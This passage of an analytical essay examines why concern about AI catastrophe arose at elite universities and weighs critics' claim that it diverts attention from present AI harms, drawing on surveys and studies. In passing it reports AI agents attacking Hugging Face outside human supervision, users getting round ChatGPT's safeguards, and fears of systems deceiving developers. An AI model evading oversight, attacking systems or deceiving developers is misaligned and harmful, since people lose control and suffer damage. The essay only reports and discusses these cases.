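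The worry also reached people outside universities. Two parents at a school hockey game in New Jersey asked their congressman, Josh Gottheimer, what was going on, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. A pastor in Miami answered questions about AI at a Bible study. Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sold more copies in one day than it usually does in a week. Palisade Research, a non-profit usually funded by grants, received several donations from individuals, including one of $40,000.

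This attention did not persuade everyone. A counsellor in Detroit sent her friends a clip of Coxon, and a few agreed while others thought her "the weird friend". At an event in the San Francisco Bay Area that week, one investor spoke to about a dozen chief executives, none of whom took the threat to humanity seriously. The same report calls the view that AI will cause extinction a fringe opinion among industry experts. That is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because an expert who gives extinction a 10 percent chance still thinks it probably won't happen.

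Lichtenberg offers two explanations for Coxon's reach that have little to do with whether he was right. The first is that Americans had turned against data centres in the spring, so his warning about AI companies reached people who already distrusted them. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Several of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic also made his claim more credible by publicly supporting him, including Evan Hubinger, whose estimate was more than 10 percent.

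### Why selective universities came first

Concern about AI catastrophe extends beyond elite universities and may not be stronger there. But organised commitment began at these universities, with research posts, courses, and students willing to change careers. The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross tried to explain this kind of commitment in a 2005 paper on scientific and intellectual movements, by which they meant groups that pursue a research programme against resistance from other academics.

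Frickel and Gross expect such a movement to emerge when people of high standing are unhappy with the dominant ideas in their field. It is more likely to succeed if it can get jobs, money and prestige, and if its members can meet potential recruits in places such as seminars and laboratories. Its members also have to present their ideas in terms that other academics already care about.

AI safety fits much of this. Stuart Russell was already eminent when he argued that AI researchers should rethink how they give machines goals, and so was Martin Rees when he helped found the Cambridge centre. Scholars like these can spend years on an odd idea with little risk to their careers, and they mostly work at famous universities. Donors paid for positions. Reading groups and retreats brought people together, and the Harvard and MIT groups presented alignment as an interesting technical problem.

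The theory fits the concern's first years less well. Yudkowsky had no academic position, and he and others worked out much of the argument on internet forums. The theory may better explain how universities took up the idea than where it came from. It also explains little about hockey parents in New Jersey, because it concerns movements that need to win over scholars.

Four explanations for the elite pattern are common, and they predict different things.

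| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Organised recruitment and money | Groups start where organisers and funders look first, and concern is higher among the people they reach |
| The appeal of abstract, quantitative, high-stakes problems | Strong technical students take an interest wherever they study, even without a recruiter |
| Closeness to AI companies and expert mentors | Groups do best near the companies and near experts who are worried |
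| Visible progress in AI | Concern rises in many places at once, including among people no group has reached |

#### Recruitment and money

The groups' locations fit the recruitment explanation well. Funders expected to find the most talented people at selective universities, and the 2026 campaign to start new groups again targeted mostly those universities.

But funders did not start most of the early groups. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative says that a group has usually depended on an "ultra-rare" student who stepped forward with little guidance, and that organisers had seldom looked for founders. One of the campaign's advisers, however, has helped to start or mentor more than 50 groups. Even so, early money seems to have gone mainly to students who were already worried, and it helped them reach others and keep going.

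There is some evidence that hearing the arguments changes people's minds. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a short talk about his book at Harvard, then discussed objections to it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it, Kestin and Soares report. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

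The speaker and his host ran this survey about their own event, and people answered it minutes after listening to them. The audience was also unusual, since its median estimate was already around 50 percent before the talk and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which is a lot after about an hour on a question that divides people who have studied it for years. A club that reaches first-year students early could clearly influence them, at least for a while.

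#### The appeal of the problem

The second explanation is that students who have always been good at hard problems like hearing that the most important problem in the world is also one of the hardest. The Harvard survey gives this some support, because students who had taken a class on AI agreed with the extinction statement more often. They may have enjoyed hard problems, or learned something in class that worried them. Organisers also advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes, so recruitment could produce the same result.

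Surveys of effective altruists have repeatedly found that they are mostly young, white, male and highly educated. That could mean that expected-value reasoning appeals to such people, or that the movement recruited at universities where they were common. Men at Harvard were also somewhat more likely than women to agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a priority, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

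The abstract side of the subject may matter less than people suppose. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites earlier work in which machine-learning researchers preferred technical readings to philosophical ones. That preference would help explain why the groups grew after students could run experiments on alignment, although the money arrived at about the same time. None of these surveys compares equally able students at famous and less famous universities, as a fair test would. Open Philanthropy supported groups in Hanoi and Zimbabwe as well as at Harvard, which shows that the interest does not depend on attending an Ivy League university.

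#### Closeness to companies and experts

Stanford and Berkeley are close to the leading AI companies, and students can more easily imagine a career in AI safety after meeting someone who has one. But proximity can't explain how the concern began, because OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not exist when the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005.

People close to the technology have given some of the most alarming warnings. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, said he now saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. But Christiano had already been working on alignment for years. If companies hire many of their safety staff from a community that is already worried, the staff's worry is weaker evidence that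 working there made them worried.

The views of nearby experts also matter, because mentors are likely to spread the concern only if they share it. The Bay Area, for example, was also home to the executives who dismissed Coxon's warning. Yann LeCun, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, is at New York University, but he is a prominent sceptic, and the university is on the 2026 list of places that need a new group. This is weak evidence, since it is only one campus and it did have a group in 2023.

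#### Visible progress

Advances in AI best explain why the concern spread so widely. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2061 in the first survey and 2059 in 2022. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. No student group could have shifted the views of so many researchers in so many countries in one year. At Harvard, 85 percent of students said that AI's recent progress had surprised them.

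The direction of the change is more reliable than any single date, because the dates depend on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be automated, instead of every task, the researchers' answer was 2098, which is 56 years later. Nobody has fully explained the gap.

The surge in applications to SPAR, from 2,400 to 6,000 within six months in 2026, fits this explanation too. Applicants said that the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's powerful new model, Claude Mythos, had prompted their interest. Kairos published these figures a few days before Coxon resigned, so the alarm that followed his post did not cause the surge. Applicants seem to have been reacting to what AI systems had done.

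The surge does not mean two and a half times as many people were worried. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weaker, and that good ones increased more slowly. SPAR had also grown about fivefold under Kairos, and people are more likely to apply to a well-known programme with hundreds of places. Some applicants probably heard of SPAR from a student group, so the parents in New Jersey are better evidence of concern among people whom no group had reached, but there are only two of them.

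The most plausible explanation for why concern about AI catastrophe began at elite universities is that eminent academics and donors established the subject at a few of them while AI was still unimpressive. When AI improved, worried students there could find courses, mentors and funding that students elsewhere mostly lacked. Visible progress in AI cannot explain why Oxford had an institute in 2005, why Stanford students signed up for a class on human extinction in 2019, or why students formed groups at some universities but not at others where they used the same chatbots.

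### How to compare campuses

None of the surveys described above compares similar universities with and without an AI safety group, so they cannot show how much difference a group makes. Comparing Stanford with a small college that has no group would not help, because the two differ in too many other ways. It would be better to compare one university before and after its group opened, but groups tend to open when interest is already rising, so this comparison would overstate the group's effect.

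The AI Safety Seeding Initiative could run a much better test. It has 36 target universities, many of which resemble one another, such as Duke and Vanderbilt or Williams and Swarthmore. It could pair them, toss a coin to decide which of each pair to approach first, and wait two years before approaching the other. Events such as Coxon's resignation would then affect both halves alike. Before and after the two years, researchers would ask random samples of students at all 36 whether they had joined an AI safety group, how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and how they ranked it among other problems. They would also need to ask about online courses, since students without a local group can still take a course from BlueDot Impact.

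Even this study could miss a real effect on opinion. If a new group at a university with 10,000 undergraduates convinced 100 of them, the share of believers on that campus would rise by one percentage point. But if 300 students answered at each university, or 5,400 in each half of the study, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly two points between the halves.

Effects on careers would be easier to measure than effects on opinion, because hardly anyone goes into AI safety without some encouragement. If the universities with new groups sent 60 graduates into the field and the others sent ten, the difference would be clear without a large survey. The researchers would have to keep in touch with graduates for several years, and the campaign would have to avoid contacting promising founders at the universities randomly assigned not to get a new group.

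## The argument that the concern draws attention from present harms

Critics in AI ethics think that the shift in priorities toward AI catastrophe leaves people whom AI already harms worse off. "The conversation is just hijacked," Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, said in the 2023 article in the Anchorage Daily News. A comparison of similar campuses could show how many students an AI safety group persuades, but not what those students would otherwise have worked on or what their funders would have supported.

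The complaint reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models. Four of the paper's authors, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes present harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated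 systems".

Mitchell, who had moved from Google to Hugging Face, also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's story about AI benefited the institute's supporters, who included Elon Musk's foundation. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop reproduced, Bender called it ahistorical to describe the quarrel as a schism. A schism divides people who once belonged together, and in her view the people who study actual harms never belonged with those whose fears are "inspired by fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs.'" She is right that the two fields had different origins, although some researchers now work in both.

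The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, were more conciliatory in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They accept that advanced AI may be dangerous but consider the technical research agenda inadequate. They want a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers in other fields have long worked this way.

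### The harms the critics mean

The critics' examples include racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, and models that companies train on artists' work without paying for it. Gebru also studies the people who label data for AI companies, many of them in poorer countries. She told TIME that imagining a sentient machine with no humans involved helps hide these workers.

Face recognition software can cause such harm. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members to people the police had arrested. About 20 percent of members were people of colour, but they accounted for nearly 40 percent of the false matches.

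Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default setting, which reports a match at a confidence score of 80 percent, and that police should set it to 99 percent. This was a fair criticism of the test, but a police officer could have left the default in place too. The ACLU also opposed police use of the technology however accurate it became, because accurate software would make it easier to track people at a protest.

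*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the dispute between the ACLU and Amazon over face recognition to show how vague the word "safety" is. For Amazon, safety was largely a matter of choosing the right setting for the software, while the ACLU wanted to protect people from the police force that used it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him overnight after a different face recognition program wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

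### The premises of the argument

The claim that concern about catastrophe diverts attention from present harms depends on three premises: attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited; stories about catastrophe compete with present harms for them; and present harms receive less as a result. Some critics add that companies or donors benefit. The table shows which premises each complaint depends on.

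| Complaint | Attention is limited | Catastrophe competes for it | Present harms lose | Companies or donors benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru: the conversation is "hijacked" | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Mitchell: the pause letter's story suits its backers | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Bender: fears of rogue AI rest on fantasy | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
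| Lazar and Nelson: the technical agenda is too narrow | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

Bender, Lazar and Nelson could therefore be right even if concern about catastrophe had never diverted money from anyone else. Only Gebru's complaint depends on that diversion.

Attention is limited in the short run, because a congressional office can only deal with so many subjects in a week. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue on AI and power, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?"

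But concern about catastrophe does not always take attention from present harms. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that alarm about catastrophe could make people take all of AI's effects on society more seriously. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. If it gives four of them to catastrophe, six remain for present harms. But if the alarm leads it to hold twenty hearings and give eight to catastrophe, twelve remain for present harms, two more than before.

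In both cases, the share of hearings about present harms falls from 100 to 60 percent. A critic who measures shares and a defender who counts hearings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same committee. Determining which case is closer to what happened requires evidence.

The clearest example of diversion would be a company that cut jobs dealing with present harms and spent the money on preventing catastrophe. Lazar and Nelson describe something close to this when they write that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety even as they cut "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harms from current products. But the companies may have cut those teams to save money and would have done so anyway.

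The claim that AI companies benefit from concern about catastrophe proves less than critics sometimes suggest. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how OpenAI and other companies adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" and made it central to their marketing. A product may well seem more impressive if people think it could take over the world. But a warning can be correct even if it helps companies sell their products. The marketing motive also explains a company's boasts better than it explains a letter asking companies to stop training.

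Even if concern about catastrophe diverts resources, people should not necessarily drop it. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", and if she is right, almost any money spent on it is wasted, but if there is a serious chance of catastrophe, some diversion may be justified. Häggström considers whether there is such a chance the central issue, and complains that AI ethicists who want less talk of extinction rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for it.

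### Gebru and Torres on "TESCREAL"

In April 2024 Gebru and Émile P. Torres, who had found Bostrom's old email, made a broader accusation in *First Monday*. Torres had spent ten years in the movement the paper criticised and had worked on AI safety. Gebru and Torres used "TESCREAL" for a bundle of seven ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

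Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's history of these ideas. The history starts with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres describe one wave that began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and another in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvements possible within a single generation. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres connect the other six ideologies to it through shared ideas and members. They cite statements by leading figures and the community's preoccupation with IQ as evidence that discriminatory attitudes have survived.

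Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of the race. According to Torres, the founders of DeepMind had absorbed the idea that superintelligence would bring either utopia or extinction before Google saw that the technology could make money.

The paper's version of the diversion argument uses all four premises. Gebru and Torres argue that companies building AGI can claim to protect humanity while making unsafe products, gaining power and escaping responsibility for harms they have already caused. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* makes the same accusation about how the companies talk about "safety".

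The paper also contains an engineering argument unrelated to eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Gebru and Torres write that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". A hospital can test a program that diagnoses one disease because the staff know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete list of tests for a program that is supposed to do everything. Many AI safety researchers would agree, since they worry about systems that pass every test and then fail in a new situation.

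The historical argument is weaker, because the origins of a claim about what AI will do don't settle whether it is true. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, partly to study heredity. Researchers now use these methods to measure racial bias in algorithms, and Galton's role in developing them doesn't make the results wrong.

Knowing where an argument came from can still help us decide what to check. Some arguments that AI could take over treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have far more of than any person. It is reasonable to ask whether that assumption came from IQ testing and whether it holds for machines. The character of the people advising a government also matters when it has to take their advice on trust.

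In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share, but argues that it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives, while Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections.

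According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky is closer to Torres on that question than to Andreessen, although the label groups him with Andreessen.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI could cause extinction within 30 years. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. That fits people who fear for their own children, but it goes a little too far as a general claim, because someone who counts trillions of future lives has a reason to act on a much smaller chance of extinction.

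Häggström objects to how Gebru and Torres quote their opponents. Geoffrey Hinton had said that machines replacing us was a more serious threat than bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres left out the last clause, and without it Hinton sounds as if he does not care about present harms.

### What defenders of the concern reply

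Mike Levine, the Open Philanthropy spokesman, said in 2023 that present harms and rogue AI share a root problem, which is that AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar argument in December 2022, after ChatGPT's first users got around the measures meant to stop it from using racist slurs or explaining how to make methamphetamine. He thought people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared that AI would kill them should work together, because companies did not know how to control their systems.

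This reply is convincing when applied to chatbots. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that researchers may test the same model for hate speech and for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. A better way of controlling what the model writes could help with both.

The reply doesn't work as well for the critics' other examples, in which the system works as its owner intends and the people it harms object to what the owner wants. A lender's program may predict defaults exactly as its programmers intended, using records shaped by decades of discrimination. Companies copied artists' work on purpose. Raising Rekognition's threshold would have reduced false matches, but police could still use accurate software to follow protesters.

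Levine also argued that catastrophe was the neglected subject. He compared it to Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics, which people had also regarded as theoretical before the coronavirus. The comparison is a good one, because if many organisations already work on one problem and almost none on another, the next dollar may do more good when spent on the second, even if the first is causing more suffering today.

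However, the risk of AI catastrophe is much less neglected now than it was in 2016, and present harms can be neglected too. If companies were closing the teams that worked on present harms, as Lazar and Nelson reported, that work might have been a gap for donors to fill.

Häggström, who says he sympathizes mostly with AI safety, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet. But he found that nearly all such calls came from AI ethics, and that people in AI safety hardly ever complained to him about the work ethicists do. He concludes that the hostility is less mutual than people think. An ethicist could answer that AI safety has generous donors and influence with governments, so it has little reason to ask anyone else to step aside.

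Häggström also offers three psychological explanations, which he admits are speculative, for why AI ethicists dismiss the danger. Some may have made fun of science fiction so often that they came to believe AI safety was silly. Others may see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, which makes it hard to think about a disaster that would kill everyone. Finally, he partly blames his own side, whose appeals to generations in the distant future may have made the danger seem less urgent.

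The political explanation has the same fault as the history of eugenics, because it suggests why people hold a view without showing that the view is false. His advice to his own side is more useful. He recommends talking less about future generations and more about the danger to people alive now.

The two sides also support some of the same remedies. Gebru and her co-authors attacked the pause letter but endorsed parts of it. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for independent audits of AI companies, mainly to address harms such as discrimination. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable for catastrophic harm.

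Auditors and courts could in principle deal with both kinds of harm, but whether they do depends on what the audits test and what the laws cover. An auditor who checks whether a model can help someone build a weapon learns nothing about whether it rejects Black mortgage applicants. If a liability law covers only disasters with mass casualties or huge financial losses, it doesn't help a man whom the police arrested by mistake. Tech Policy Press noted in 2024 that a model could be safe under SB 1047 and fail the White House's standard, or the reverse.

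### Whose safety

Critics answer that talk of a common cause does not create common priorities. During the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?" The threat is not existential in the technical sense, since humanity would survive, but Harris was asking why the summit should start from that definition, which the woman in her example had no part in choosing.

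Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, from the same month, draws on research about American prisons to warn that calls for safety can turn demands for structural change into administrative projects. In the dispute over Rekognition, for example, a regulator could have required the 99 percent setting and declared the software safe without asking the people police would scan whether they wanted it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* proposes formal ways for people to dissent before, during and after such a decision.

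This is the critics' best argument, because it doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Even someone who expects a catastrophe can agree that people wrongly arrested because of face recognition should have a say in the rules for it. But the argument gives those people no special authority on whether a future system would deceive its developers, and it is no reason to stop studying that question.

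One way to settle the matter is to define AI safety broadly, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini do. They think the name matters because a field's boundaries affect whom politicians treat as experts. Under their definition, a government that invited only specialists in catastrophe to an AI safety summit would leave out half the field.

The broad definition carries some risk for the critics, because a company could adopt it, spend its whole safety budget on one kind of harm and still claim credit for working on both. Critics would do better to examine how a company spends that budget than what it calls the work.

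Researchers who focus on present harms and those who focus on future ones have at least talked to each other. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023, which Lazar helped to organise. AI safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics met to work out how AI safety could reduce both kinds of harm.

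### The dispute in 2026

Critics repeated the main charges in 2026. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, although people use the idea to decide where resources go. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, recommends a book that traces AI's harms to eugenics and rejects both the industry's promises and the fear of doom.

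Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They want researchers and regulators to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and governments build AI into society. Some of the papers they criticise define dangerous AI by its consciousness or sentience, though the main arguments for concern require neither. The review includes only papers from two academic databases, so it misses much of the field's work on forums and preprint sites.

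Bareis and his colleagues repeat the mistake that Brennan found in "TESCREAL". They say that Andreessen's ties to Vice-President JD Vance helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of that agenda, and President Trump's AI adviser attacked a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in 2025.

These three works appeared before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Ball wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* in October, after the attack and the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. He argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists assume the people who build the technology must know best. He also quotes Bender, who was still objecting to how news outlets decided who counts as an expert. Ball is right that Coxon's job was a poor reason to believe him, since Coxon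 was a junior researcher.

The article's subheading goes further and calls the threat to humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". The history does not support this, since Wiener's warning and Bostrom's institute both came long before OpenAI. Torres's account, in which people with these hopes and fears later founded the companies, fits the dates much better.

Neither side seems to have changed its position much, but those who fear catastrophe have changed their arguments in the direction Häggström suggested. Coxon and Hubinger both spoke of a danger within ten years, so neither needed to mention distant generations.

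The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to sort harms into present and future. AI agents acted outside human supervision, as AI safety researchers had feared, and harmed a real company, which employed Mitchell when she criticised the pause letter in 2023. The attack also matches DAIR's description of harm that follows from a corporation's decision to deploy an automated system. Both sides could therefore call for OpenAI to be held liable for the damage without agreeing on whether AI might cause human extinction.

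## What studies show about attention, money, people and policy

Whether concern about AI catastrophe takes anything from people AI harms today depends on what would have happened without that concern. An editor might have replaced a story about extinction with one about face recognition or football, and a donor might have paid for tenants' lawyers or malaria nets instead of work on rogue AI. The answer can differ for attention, research, money, careers and laws, so each needs its own comparison.

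### Public attention and the news

A good way to test how warnings of catastrophe affect the public's attention is to compare people who have just read them with similar people who have not. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans that June.

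In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, along with the opening lines of the articles. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be, although not every experiment included all three questions.

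The warnings made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the warnings changed ratings of immediate harms.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
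| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value shows how likely chance would be to produce a change at least that large if the warnings had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing dozens of hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and by that standard the only clear effect on people's views of immediate harms was an increase in concern.

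The fall of 0.42 points is the best evidence for the critics, and it just missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of much more than 0.2 points would be surprising. But half the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so the third could not show whether Britons react differently.

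In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the qualified claim that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, went further and said that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments cannot support that stronger claim, because they tested only what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines.

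A survey respondent can also worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. But a newspaper editor has only one front page, a legislator can hold only so many hearings, and a dean with one vacancy can hire only one person. An experiment that reproduced the editor's choice would replace stories about present harms with stories about extinction, whereas the control group here read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi asked people in the earlier experiments to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their short article gives effect sizes only for the ratings.

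Counts of news stories come closer to measuring what editors do. In a sample of AI coverage from 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental risks. Catastrophe evidently did not dominate the coverage. But a single ranking cannot show whether present harms would have had more space without the attention to existential risks. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same newspapers from before the warnings of spring 2023 through the alarm of September 2026.

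*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) suggests using the news to bring social context into risk assessments, which often focus on the technology. If regulators did this, they could overlook risks that get little coverage when writing rules.

In a rough comparison of Google searches, people searched more for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings. Searches about lethal autonomous weapons fell. ChatGPT was drawing people to the whole subject, so the increases do not show that the warnings helped. In a simple statistical model meant to adjust for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk were associated with somewhat fewer searches about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model showed no clear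 effect for most of the other topics, but it could easily have missed other causes.

The warnings also drew attention to their critics. Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker both gained Twitter followers faster around that time. *Big bang, low bar* describes a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday and a similarly dismissive *Washington Post* article published a week later. Such articles were partly about present harms, which a researcher would miss by counting them as coverage of extinction.

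Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about existential risk have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. The researchers, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If campaigners who fear catastrophe take this advice, they will spend more time talking about present harms. The test was run almost a year before the alarm of September 2026, so people may respond differently now.

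### Research

A computer science department that hires someone to work on catastrophic risk might otherwise have hired a specialist in fairness or robotics, or nobody. No study described here compares such decisions. The available studies look at what researchers write about and who they write with. This is useful for understanding the divide, but it is only indirect evidence that work on catastrophic risk draws resources away from other work.

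For their study of AI safety and AI ethics, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers. They chose 114 keywords for safety, such as "power-seeking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for ethics, such as "racial bias" and "worker surveillance". They found 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. Too many of these were irrelevant, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and narrow the set to 6,442.

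Of these, 2,874 papers matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Such an even split would be unlikely if work on catastrophe had driven ethics out of the main conferences. But two conferences devoted to AI's effects on society supplied 1,349 of the papers, so the choice of conferences affected the balance. The totals also combine 2020 to 2025, which hides any trend.

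Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by field, using the keywords in their papers, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. Some of this agreement comes from the method, because a joint paper affects the labels of everyone who wrote it. If two people write a paper about jailbreaking together, for example, it pushes both of them towards the safety label.

The 83.1 percent figure also depends on how the calculation treats authors who work on both subjects, who made up 51 percent of authors with at least two papers. The separate figures for safety authors (73.5 percent) and ethics authors (68.2 percent) produce the overall figure exactly if the calculation uses only two groups, which means it either leaves out the mixed authors or assigns them to one side. The two fields are probably separate, but less neatly than the headline figure suggests.

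The study's warning that contact between the fields depends on very few people has even weaker support. Its abstract says that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections, but the results table counts authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, because well-connected people link most parts of a research network whatever its members study.

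The distance between safety researchers and ethics researchers in the co-author network is a better sign of separation. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels were random. But only 15 percent of pairs within ethics were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

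Diversion would require people, posts or grants to move from one field to the other, and even complete separation between the fields would not show that. Cardiologists and oncologists seldom write papers together, but that doesn't mean heart research takes money from cancer research. The same conference records could help by showing whether authors who began with papers on bias later switched to safety more often than the reverse.

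Much AI safety research resembles the testing that engineers do on aircraft, so a growing number of safety papers would not necessarily mean more work on catastrophe. *AI Safety for Everyone*, a 2025 review by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, sorted 383 papers by the risk they addressed. The largest group was about noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system fail at an ordinary task such as classifying images. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

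The review probably makes safety research look more ordinary than it is, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for words such as "safe" and "robust", which engineers use often. Their search also ended in November 2023. Still, a critic who counts every safety paper as a paper about extinction would greatly overestimate what research on catastrophe has taken from other subjects.

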